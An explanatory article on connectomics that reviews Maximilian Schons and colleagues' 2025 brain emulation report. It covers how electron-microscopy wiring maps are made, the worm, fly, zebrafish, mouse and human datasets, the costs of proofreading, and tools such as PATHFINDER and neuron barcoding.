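# Maximilian Schons on progress and bottlenecks in connectomics

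## What did Schons and his co-authors assess, and how is a connectome made?

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps how neurons connect. Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system, and synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in a specified part of it, and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first connectome in 1986, for a worm with about 300 neurons. They have since mapped whole fruit fly brains, but not the whole brain of any mammal.

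Maximilian Schons is a physician who led a review of how far this work has advanced brain emulation. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 2008 roadmap by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and covers what has changed since.

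The review began in November 2024, when Schons and Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student at MIT, set out to write a much shorter article. Schons recalls on the project's page, MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, that they soon found they lacked the basis for half their claims. The literature was scattered across hundreds of papers, and specialists had shared much of what they knew only in private conversation. The notes grew into 175 pages. Niccolò Zanichelli, a computational biologist, shares first authorship with Schons. The other two co-authors are Philip Shiu, who had built a model of the fruit fly brain from its connectome, and Anton Arkhipov, who leads work on mouse brain models at the Allen Institute in Seattle. A preprint came out in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026.

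Schons and his co-authors read papers, gathered the numbers into 24 shared datasets and interviewed specialists, 41 of whom they list as contributors. They ran no experiments for the review. Interviews make sense because so much in the field is unpublished, but some of the people consulted also built the tools under review. One listed contributor, Michał Januszewski, is first author of the paper on PATHFINDER, a Google system for tracing neurons described in the review as a possible step change.

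The Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded the work. In the preprint, the authors declare one competing interest, Shiu's equity in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, discloses a second, Schons's ownership of MxSchons GmbH, the firm that coordinated the project and administered the money. The authors also state there that they used large language models to search the literature, draft some passages and extract data from papers, and that they checked the results themselves.

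Schons has written two pieces for general readers on his own, and he makes firmer claims about budgets and dates in them than in the joint text. They are an online guide from October 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, and a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*. In the essay he says that emulating a human brain seemed absurd to him in 2023, but that he now finds it plausible that his readers will live to see it. He had first hoped that emulation would help align AI with human values, but he is now less certain of that because AI has developed so fast.

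### Why emulation needs a wiring map

Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a diary to explain the difference between simulation and emulation. A language model trained on a person's diary will pick up the writer's style and opinions. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This model is a simulation, whereas an emulation would contain the trace of the memory itself or report that there was no such memory.

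Zanichelli and colleagues say that getting that far requires researchers to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the brain's wiring, and build computer models that combine the two. The wiring map shows which neurons a model should connect. The recordings add information the map lacks, such as how often and when each neuron fires. The authors consider an accurate connectome one of the minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. The project's short summary, MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, names experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms.

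A connectome alone is not enough to simulate an animal, and the worm is the standard example. Its wiring has been public since 1986, but there is still no convincing digital worm. In the essay, Schons attributes this to a lack of activity data. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, in animals that cannot move. When the worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow.

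### From tissue to connectome

Nearly every connectome that shows synapses comes from electron microscopy (EM), which forms images with beams of electrons instead of light. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres, which is too coarse to trace the smallest parts of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron's body, at around 50 nanometres wide. The synaptic cleft, the gap that a signal crosses at a synapse, measures 20 to 30 nanometres. Specialists therefore ask for voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At 10 nanometres, the thinnest axon is five voxels across and the cleft two or three. At 20 nanometres, the axon is only two or three voxels across and the cleft about one, which leaves very little for software to trace. Even 10-nanometre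 voxels are too large to show gap junctions, through which neurons couple electrically, because these are only about 2 nanometres wide.

The first step is fixation. As researchers kill the animal, they perfuse its brain with chemicals that hold the structure in place. They then remove the brain and stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out under the beam. The stain marks every cell in the volume, but the resulting greyscale image shows outlines and reveals little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases or which receptors sit at its synapses.

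Then comes slicing. A large brain must first go into slabs about a millimetre thick, and clean cuts of that kind get harder as brains get bigger. After that, laboratories differ:

- In serial-section transmission EM, technicians cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and collect them on a support, and the beam passes through each one.
- In serial block-face EM, a diamond knife inside the microscope shaves 25 to 100 nanometres off the block, the microscope images the fresh surface, and the shaving is lost.
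- In focused ion beam EM, a beam of ions mills away only 5 to 20 nanometres at a time. That is fine enough for voxels as small in depth as they are in width, but block-face cutting is faster over large areas.

Imaging is slow because even one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometres. The fastest scanning microscopes split their beam into 91 beams and peak at 3.6 billion voxels a second, which would image the cube in a little over three days. Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective rate at 100 to 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime and sample changes, so the same cube takes roughly two to four months.

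Software then has to align the images so that a fibre leaving one image enters the next in the right place. An axon 1 millimetre long, cutting straight through slices spaced 20 nanometres apart, crosses 50,000 images. Poor alignment is a dominant cause of later mistakes. The best result that Zanichelli and colleagues cite is a misalignment in 0.06% of image pairs, or about 30 bad joins in a stack of 50,000. Not every bad join will break a given axon, but the thinnest axons tolerate little misalignment.

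The next step is segmentation, in which software divides the images into separate cells. People once did this by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron on average in one early fly project. Neural networks now do most of it. One widely used type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outwards, identifying at each step which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell. Other networks, trained on human-labelled examples, detect the synapses. Software then assigns each synapse to the cells on either side of it, producing a graph, which lists the neurons and the connections between them.

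The graph will contain two kinds of errors. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so synapses on a stray piece can't be matched to a known cell and real connections are missing from the map. A merge error joins two neurons, which adds connections that do not exist. Finding and correcting these errors is called proofreading. Until recently, people did this by scrolling through the images, and in mammalian tissue it has cost more than any other step.

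### Why rare errors matter

In his guide, Schons calls the underlying problem the "tyranny of scale", a phrase from a workshop series of the US National Institutes of Health. He takes an error rate of 0.001%, or one mistake per 100,000 images. A 1-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images, which gives half an error on average. If errors are independent, the chance that the axon has none is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%.

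Axons in larger brains can run for centimetres. A 1-centimetre axon crosses 500,000 images, so at the same error rate it would have five errors on average, and fewer than one in a hundred such axons would be traced without a mistake. Tracing 99 in 100 correctly would require an error rate of about one in 50 million. This calculation is simplified. Real errors cluster, since a torn or missing section damages every fibre that passes through it. The calculation also ignores the axon's branches, each of which adds more chances for error. But it explains why software that looks nearly perfect on a small block can still fail on a whole brain, and why mapping a fly brain was feasible long before mapping a mouse brain.

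### Mapping dead tissue and recording living brains

None of these steps has to happen fast, because fixed tissue keeps. A laboratory can section and image it for years, spread the slabs over many microscopes, and run the segmentation again when better software is available. This is the basis for Zanichelli and colleagues' central judgement that mapping a mammalian brain is "technically challenging but not fundamentally limited". The obstacles are scale, cost and labour. A torn or missing section cannot be recovered, but money and better engineering can reduce the other problems.

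Recording every neuron in a living mammal poses different problems. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper, but they damage tissue and record at most a few thousand neurons at a time. An instrument would also have to record all the neurons at once, many times a second. In mice, the largest recording covers about one million of some 70 million neurons, sampled too slowly to resolve individual signals. Even in the larval zebrafish, which is tiny and transparent, recordings cover only about 80% of neurons. The authors set the threshold for a whole brain at 90% of neurons in the preprint and 95% in the web edition, and by either measure nobody had yet recorded one at single-neuron resolution in any animal.

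The two texts differ on how firm the limit is. The joint review describes whole-brain recording at this resolution as physically infeasible in the mouse with any technology now in view, except perhaps "neural dust" (minute wireless sensors scattered through the tissue), which is speculative. It describes such recording in humans as permanently out of reach. Schons, writing alone, extends the historical trend and estimates that it will take decades in the mouse, possibly until late this century "if at all", and centuries in humans, if it is possible. Extending a trend cannot show whether there is a physical barrier ahead, so the joint review's argument, which rests on how light behaves in tissue, seems the better guide. Both texts imply that maps of mammalian brains will be far ahead of recordings from them for the next couple of decades.

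That leaves a gap for anyone who wants to emulate a mammal, which the authors propose to fill by inference. Researchers would first record neural activity and map the wiring in the same animal, using species small enough to measure almost completely. They would train models on these aligned datasets to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then apply the models to mammalian connectomes. As some evidence that this could work, Zanichelli and colleagues cite 2021 experiments in which Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same tissue by EM, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Schons still calls the approach speculative. That seems right, because the experiments covered one property of synapses in one region of cortex, and nobody has shown that structure also predicts how excitable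 a neuron is or how its synapses change with use.

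## Which brains have been mapped, and how completely?

Biologists have finished connectomes for worms, fruit flies and a few other small invertebrates. For fish, mice and humans, they have images in which software has identified the cells, but people have checked only part of the result. These stages are easy to confuse because software can produce impressive counts of neurons and synapses before anyone has proofread its work. Those counts still include the errors where the software split one neuron into several or merged several into one, so a neuron's list of partners is reliable only after proofreading.

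### The worm

White and colleagues took about 15 years to produce the 1986 connectome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The whole animal has a volume of roughly 0.002 cubic millimetres, and its 300 or so neurons form about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions with muscles. The team first tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it was too weak, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. Because people had drawn every neuron, there were no segmentation errors to correct. A weakness of the map is that the team assembled it from sections of five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male). As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, it is therefore a composite and doesn't describe any individual worm.

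How many worms have been mapped since the first depends on what counts as complete. In his essay, Schons counts nine more with complete wiring diagrams. The joint review separates about ten datasets that cover the brain or the main neuropil, the dense tangle of fibres where neurons form synapses, from two maps of whole animals. Two worms of the same age and sex share most of the places where neurons touch, but as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections can differ, so a single connectome can't show which connections are typical of the species and which are particular to that animal.

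### The fruit fly

*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hemibrain, the first large piece of an adult fly brain to be mapped. It was reconstructed from one female and covers about half of the central brain. *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020) reports more than 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses in the hemibrain, while *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports about 20,000 neurons with 14 million synapses between them. The lower figures include only neurons that are more or less whole within the mapped block, which probably explains most of the gap. Any map of part of a brain includes many incomplete neurons because they extend beyond its edges.

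In the same paper, Dorkenwald and colleagues present FlyWire, a map of a whole adult fly brain, again from a female. Another team had imaged the brain and released the images in 2018. Fly laboratories, central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers from the public then proofread the segmentation. The map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them.

The count covers the central brain and both optic lobes, the visual centres behind the eyes, although Zanichelli and colleagues at one point mistakenly call this a reconstruction of the "central brain". Most of the neurons are visual. 77,536 lie entirely within the optic lobes and the small relay stations of the fly's simple eyes, while 32,388 lie entirely within the central brain. The others run between those regions, or into or out of the brain. The central brain is larger by volume, with 0.0103 of the 0.0175 cubic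 millimetres of neuropil.

All these neurons have been proofread, but many of their synapses are still missing from the map. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the brain, each with a sending site and a receiving site. Proofread neurons account for 93.7% of the sending sites but only 44.7% of the receiving ones, because most receiving sites are on fine twigs and proofreaders reattached fewer of those. The map shows which two neurons a synapse connects only if both its sites belong to proofread neurons, which is true of 54.5 million synapses, or about 42% of the total.

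The loss does less harm than one might expect, because two connected neurons usually share several synapses. For most of their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues accept a connection only if the map shows at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million connections. If each synapse independently had a 42% chance of being in the map, a connection with 20 real synapses would meet that threshold about 97% of the time, but one with 10 would meet it less than half the time. These figures are rough, because when a twig isn't attached to its neuron, all its synapses are lost together. Still, they suggest that the map captures strong connections well and weak ones much less reliably. The shapes of the neurons are more accurate. When proofreaders rechecked 826 central-brain neurons, the earlier versions scored 99.2% by volume against the new ones. The map does not include gap junctions.

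The male map is larger, covering both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, with the neck between them intact. Researchers can therefore trace a path from the eye to the leg muscles within one animal, where before they had to match neurons from different flies. Berg, Beckett and colleagues released the map in October 2025 in the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which *Cell* published in September 2026.

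Seven ion-beam microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres with voxels 8 nanometres wide. The map contains 166,691 neurons, including sensory fibres that enter from outside the volume. As a check, Berg and colleagues looked at the 141,780 neuronal nuclei their software had found, and 98.9% belong to a proofread neuron. They also detected 312 million receiving sites, but about 18% of these detections are false, and the software missed about 19% of the real sites.

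Proofread neurons account for 94% of the sending sites and 42% of the receiving ones. Berg and colleagues argue that a better measure is the share of synaptic connections with a known neuron on both sides, which is 40.1%, or about 125 million connections. That seems sensible, because the rate for sending sites alone makes a map look far more complete than it is.

With a brain of each sex, Berg and colleagues could also compare how similar two flies' brains are. They matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps. Types that occur in only one sex, or take a different form in each, make up 4.8% of the male central brain and 2.4% of the female one. These results support treating one fly's map as a map of the species, though matching cell types is a looser test than matching individual synapses.

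### The larval zebrafish

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the male fly map the largest brain map to date. The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate to have its whole brain mapped. Its brain measures about 0.08 cubic millimetres and has around 100,000 neurons. In 2022, Svara and colleagues imaged the whole brain of a five-day-old larva, except for the retinas. Software has since segmented the images and detected the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that proofreading was unfinished and expected it to take a few more years.

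Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded a second fish's brain activity before imaging the same brain by EM. They fixed the fish's head in place and showed it moving gratings, flashes and other scenes for about two hours, while a microscope recorded more than 70,000 neurons about once a second. Electrodes on its motor nerves picked up its attempts to swim, and the scenes moved in response. In March 2025 the team released the recordings as ZAPBench, a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict the fish's next brain activity. The first models didn't use wiring data. One of them, trained directly on the video of the brain, did no better after the researchers pre-trained it on recordings from two other fish. A connectome of this fish would let them test whether adding the wiring improves predictions.

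Schons expected that connectome in 2026. It had apparently not appeared by 3 September, when Google Research, one of the partners, still described its work on fish as ongoing. In February, *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila* called the fly maps the most complex complete connectomes available.

Completed maps of small parts of the fish brain have already been useful. Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one larva's brainstem, in a circuit that helps hold the eyes in position. Their simple model, built from this wiring, correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each group of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish.

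### A cubic millimetre of mouse, and one of human

MICrONS aligns recordings of neural activity with microscope images of the same tissue, from the visual cortex of a single mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how three institutions produced the dataset in turn. At Baylor College of Medicine, researchers showed the awake mouse film clips and artificial patterns in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. They recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons by calcium imaging, in which active cells glow. The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where staff cut the tissue into 27,972 sections. They worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the machine if it was about to ruin several sections in a row. Five microscopes imaged 26,652 of the sections in about six months. A group at Princeton then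 aligned the images and segmented them.

The block measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living brain, a little under a cubic millimetre and about 0.2% of the mouse brain. Projects now under way aim for ten times that volume. According to the segmentation, the block contains more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons, and 523 million detected synapses. By January 2025 proofreaders had cleaned up just over 1,700 axons, about 1.4% of the total if each neuron has one, and had verified more than 500,000 connections.

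Proofreading has continued since. MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* record axon extensions for 250 more cells in April 2025 and another 250 in a later release. MICrONS Explorer lists more proofread cells in the release of 27 June 2026. If each quarter added about 250 cells, the total would have reached roughly 3,000 by then, still under 3% of the neurons. The US National Institutes of Health funds this work, which according to MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality* covers chosen groups such as inhibitory neurons, glial cells and excitatory neurons with recorded activity. MICrONS is a very rich set of examples but not yet a connectome of its cubic millimetre.

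The human sample is at an even earlier stage. It is a slab of temporal cortex, 170 micrometres thick, that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the images and segmentation in 2024. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres. Proofreaders had finished 104 of the cells (0.65%) at release.

Zanichelli and colleagues twice give the sample's share of the human brain as 0.00007% and once as 0.000001%. They put the volume of a human brain at 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres. The sample's 1.05 cubic millimetres would then be 0.000075 to 0.0001% of the brain, so 0.00007% is about right and 0.000001% is some 70 to 100 times too small.

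| Dataset | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 0.002 (whole animal) | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical | all neurons traced by hand |
| FlyWire, female fly brain | 0.0175 (neuropil only) | 139,255 | 130 million detected, 54.5 million between proofread neurons | all neurons, many twigs missing |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 0.082 | 166,691 | 312 million detected, about 125 million between proofread neurons | all neurons, many twigs missing |
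| Larval zebrafish | 0.08 | about 100,000 | detected in one fish | under way |
| MICrONS, mouse cortex | just under 1 | about 120,000 | 523 million detected | about 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human cortex | 1.05 | about 16,000 cells | 150 million detected | 104 cells at release |

### Models and demonstrations built on the fly map

Before FlyWire, teams modeling the whole fly brain used about 15% of its neurons and had to estimate the connections between them, for instance from how close the cells were to each other. Researchers could learn little about particular circuits from the resulting models.

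Shiu and colleagues used the measured wiring instead in the model they published in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, lets the sum leak away over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ × *W*

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses in the map, *s*ⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites its partners and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a constant for the whole brain. The signs came from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images. *W* was the only value the team had to fit. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second brought a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

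They then switched neurons on or off in the model and compared the effects on feeding and antennal grooming with those in real flies. 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. The model also indicated that one class of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which nobody had expected.

That is a striking result for such a simple model, and good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot in these circuits. But biologists already knew both circuits well, and the test mostly checked whether activity reaches the right neurons between sense organ and muscle. Neurons in the model fire only when stimulated, whereas many real ones fire spontaneously. The model also has no gap junctions and treats dopamine as simply excitatory. Schons notes that this virtual fly cannot fly, learn or socialise.

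His essay says the model includes all 140,000 neurons, but the joint review puts the number at about 127,400. The lower number is consistent with an earlier release of FlyWire. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that this release had 127,978 neurons and that its optic lobes were about 80% complete. Most of the missing cells were light receptors, which probably matter little for feeding and grooming.

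Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues used training to fill in what a map leaves out. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system from partial maps of the optic lobe and trained it to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known properties of real visual neurons. The team also altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses and found that performance depended strongly on both. This check matters because a network with enough adjustable parts can learn many tasks whatever its wiring.

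Most of the fly demonstrations of 2026 lack such a check. After the male map came out in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running the shooter Doom, working in Minecraft and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Mineault, a specialist listed as a contributor to the joint review, welcomes the public interest but says bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly. In most of the demonstrations, signals do not travel all the way from the senses through the connectome to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on one track and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by training. Mineault argues that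 the fly's wiring is irrelevant in those cases.

His other reason also applies to more careful work. A connectome gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, and sometimes whether they excite or inhibit, but not the current each synapse passes, the delay before it acts or the electrical properties of the receiving neuron. Modellers have to guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them. Because the male map includes the nerve cord, a simulated brain can now send commands to a simulated body along the fly's own wiring. But Mineault still regards a complete loop from sensation to movement, through an intact connectome, as an unsolved research problem.

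## Why does checking the map cost so much, and can software do it?

Proofreading a fly neuron now takes less than half an hour. Tracing one by hand took 11.2 hours in 2018, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but hand tracing was dependable. In *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, Zheng and colleagues (2018) asked three pairs of people to trace part of the same neuron independently. The results were almost identical, and the only input that one of the pairs missed had few synapses.

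After software did the first pass, proofreading the hemibrain's roughly 25,000 neurons took 50 to 100 person-years, or four to eight hours per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. Schons gives about 33 person-years for FlyWire's 139,255 neurons. That is 28 minutes per neuron at 2,000 hours a year, or 20 minutes at 1,400 hours, which matches his range of 20 to 30 minutes. FlyWire's proofreading was faster partly because it left many of the twigs unattached.

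A mouse neuron takes far longer. Zanichelli and colleagues allow about 40 hours for just the local axon of one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. The axon is long, thin and highly branched, and at every loose end a proofreader has to decide whether it really stops there or the software lost it. Boergens, Berning and colleagues (2017) found that trained people using a purpose-built viewer could follow axons through mammalian cortex at about 1.5 millimetres an hour, which would be some 60 millimetres in 40 hours. E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit working on a different way to trace neurons, points out that about 1,500 mouse neurons in MICrONS needed over a million manual fixes, or nearly 700 per neuron.

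### What a neuron costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. These figures cover the whole process of preparation, slicing, imaging, reconstruction and proofreading. The researchers used their best estimates for three projects (the worm, the fly and the fish) and asked specialists about current costs. Schons gives a figure of $214 per neuron for the fly.

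Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons gives about $5 million for the worm, $30 million for the fly and $10 million for the fish. The fish figure is the least certain because nobody has finished proofreading a whole fish brain, so part of it must be a forecast. The fly figure shows that proofreading doesn't always account for most of the cost. Schons's own cost model budgets $150,000 a year per employee. At that rate, FlyWire's 33 person-years of proofreading cost about $5 million, or $36 of the $214 per neuron.

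For rodents, Schons gives $1,000 per neuron, but he uses the number in two ways. In the guide it is the end-to-end price, while in the essay Schons gives it as the price of "proofreading alone". Forty hours of work would cost $1,000 at $25 an hour and $400 at $10 an hour. No team has finished proofreading a large mouse volume, so there is no final bill to check either figure against. The bill for a mouse's 70 million neurons depends heavily on which price one picks:

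| Price per neuron | Where it comes from | Cost for 70 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Schons, for rodents | $70 billion |
| $400 | 40 hours at $10 an hour | $28 billion |
| $100 | current end-to-end price in small animals | $7 billion |
| $10 | Schons, target for an affordable mouse connectome | $700 million |

E11 Bio's extrapolation from MICrONS, "tens of billions of dollars", matches the top two rows. Both rows are probably too high for the average neuron, because the 40-hour figure comes from large cells in the cortex, while more than half of a mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum.

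The most commonly cited estimate comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome. Its summary puts proofreading a mouse brain at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and gives no price. Schons's essay puts the cost at $7 to 21 billion. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, gives the same range in a chart he adapted from Wellcome's report for E11 Bio. The chart also lists proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would total $14 to 30 billion, so its figures are not quite consistent. The joint review says only that proofreading would cost more than $1 billion.

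Wages explain much of the gap. If 100,000 person-years cost $7 billion, each costs $70,000, or $35 an hour. At $10 an hour, the same work would cost $2 billion. The amount of labour is also uncertain. *MoGen*, a Google paper (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), cites 300,000 person-years as Wellcome's lower estimate, three times the number in Wellcome's summary. At $70,000 a year, that comes to $21 billion, so the difference between the two labour figures may explain the dollar range.

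Payne says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost. In his chart, imaging costs $300 million and aligning and segmenting the images costs $800 million, so proofreading's share is 86% if it costs $7 billion and 95% if it costs $21 billion.

### How PATHFINDER judges a neuron's shape

Segmentation networks process a small part of the image at a time. Where an axon gets very thin or the image is poor, the network may stop too early, splitting the axon, or leak into the neighbouring cell. A person can often spot the mistake from the overall shape, and several groups have tried to automate this. Schmidt, Motta and colleagues (2024), in *RoboEM*, built software that steers along an axon from one image to the next. When run on loose axon ends in the human cortex sample, it repaired 57% of the splits, which still left 28 per millimetre, down from 65.

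Google's PATHFINDER, which came out in 2025, works on whole fragments. It starts from a flood-filling segmentation that leaves most neurons in many pieces, then finds pieces that might belong together and tries the possible joins. A classifier called SHAPE scores each result by how much it looks like part of a real neuron. SHAPE's input is a cloud of points sampled from the candidate's surface, within 10 micrometres of some spot along its length, rather than the microscope images. PATHFINDER uses the scores to search combinations of joins for the best reconstruction of all the axons in the volume.

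The developers had a block of mouse cortex in which people had already proofread every axon and every dendrite (the branches on which neurons receive signals). They trained SHAPE on 1,795 of the axons and kept 263 for validation. They used pieces of proofread axons as examples of plausible shapes and made implausible ones by joining pieces of two different neurons.

The user sets the score below which PATHFINDER rejects a shape. A stricter setting gives fewer merge errors but more splits. Rieger and colleagues report that the setting with the fewest errors overall leaves 0.79 per millimetre of axon. PATHFINDER's developers say this is about a tenth of the error rate of the best earlier method. The comparison with RoboEM's 28 splits is less fair, because the two teams used tissue from different species and imaged it differently.

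If errors occur at random at a rate of 0.79 per millimetre, a 1-millimetre axon has a 45% chance of having none. A 1-centimetre axon would have about eight on average, and fewer than one in 2,000 axons of that length would have none. People would therefore have to check almost every long axon in a mouse brain.

Training data limits how good SHAPE can get, so Rieger and colleagues built a second model, MoGen, to generate artificial neuron fragments. They used it only for the implausible examples, which are still wrong joins even when generated badly. A badly generated axon labelled "real" would teach the classifier something false. Replacing a tenth of the implausible examples with generated ones lowered PATHFINDER's error rate by 4.4%, to 0.76 errors per millimetre. Replacing half of them made the classifier slightly worse than replacing none.

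### Would the gain hold for a whole mouse?

PATHFINDER's developers estimate that it speeds up proofreading by up to 84 times. Schons turns this into a rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, which is 84 times an earlier rate of 800. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, so the work would take

5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

or about 3,700 person-years. At $10 an hour that is $74 million, which is less than the cost of imaging the brain. At the $150,000 a year in Schons's cost model, it is about $560 million.

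Schons's baseline is inconsistent. He equates 800 cubic micrometres an hour with Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, but at that rate a mouse brain would take about 310,000 person-years, close to the 300,000 that Rieger and colleagues use. If 100,000 is the right starting point, people were already checking 2,500 cubic micrometres an hour, and a rate of 67,200 would be a 27-fold gain. The 7.4 million hours needed at that rate would stay the same.

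Rieger and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of "wires" and that millions of errors would remain in it. If it contained 4 kilometres of axon, 0.79 errors per millimetre would make about 3.2 million errors. At the new rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, people would have about 15,000 hours to fix them, or about 17 seconds to find, judge and correct each one.

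Proofreaders have been slower than that so far. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained software on the decisions people had made while proofreading the male fly map, then let it attach 200,000 fragments to neurons automatically. They estimated that this saved four person-years, or 2.4 minutes per fragment. The MICrONS figures are roughly consistent with this, since 700 fixes at 2.4 minutes each would take 28 hours, compared with the 40 hours for a pyramidal neuron. If each of PATHFINDER's remaining errors took 2.4 minutes to fix, a mouse brain would need about 64 million hours, over eight times as many as Schons's rate implies. This estimate is rough, because proofreaders could ignore errors on stray pieces with few synapses, and better tools might make each decision quicker. But it suggests that a budget based on "up to 84 times" would be optimistic.

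The budget also assumes that the rate holds throughout the brain, but the test covered one small block of cortex, and neurons in other regions have different shapes. In a whole brain, axons also have to be traced across cuts between slabs and through damaged sections, and E11 Bio says nobody has traced neurons through even 1 millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. *The songbird basal ganglia connectome* (Rother, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025), which covers a group of structures deep in the brain, reports merge errors in only six of 500 automatically reconstructed neurons of the most thoroughly tested type. However, the axons that run from one region to another, which are much of the reason to map a whole brain, were still in fragments in every class of neuron that has them.

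### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its method, PRISM, researchers insert genes for 18 marker proteins into a mouse's brain so that each neuron makes a random combination of them, which serves as its barcode. They then expand the tissue about fivefold, stain it with antibodies in several rounds and record where each protein appears. The proteins fill the whole cell, so any piece of an axon should carry the same barcode as its cell body.

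Software can use this to correct its own work. If two pieces on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them was lost in a damaged section. If the barcode changes partway along a supposed neuron, the software has probably merged two cells. In a pilot study in mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. That figure applies only to neurons that carry a barcode, and it isn't comparable to PATHFINDER's 84, which measures the speed of human proofreading.

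Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. If *M* barcodes are equally likely, the probability that a neuron shares its barcode with none of *N* others is about e^(−*N*/*M*). In a block with 120,000 neurons, like MICrONS, that probability is 63%. For 99% of neurons to have a unique barcode, *M* must be about 100 times *N*, which requires 33 proteins in a mouse and 43 in a human.

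Zanichelli and colleagues use a 25-protein barcode as their example for a human brain. It has 33.6 million combinations for 86 billion neurons, so about 2,600 neurons would share each one. This overlap matters less because, at a break in an axon, the software only has to choose among the pieces nearby. Even with 1,000 candidates, the chance that any wrong one matches is about 1 in 34,000.

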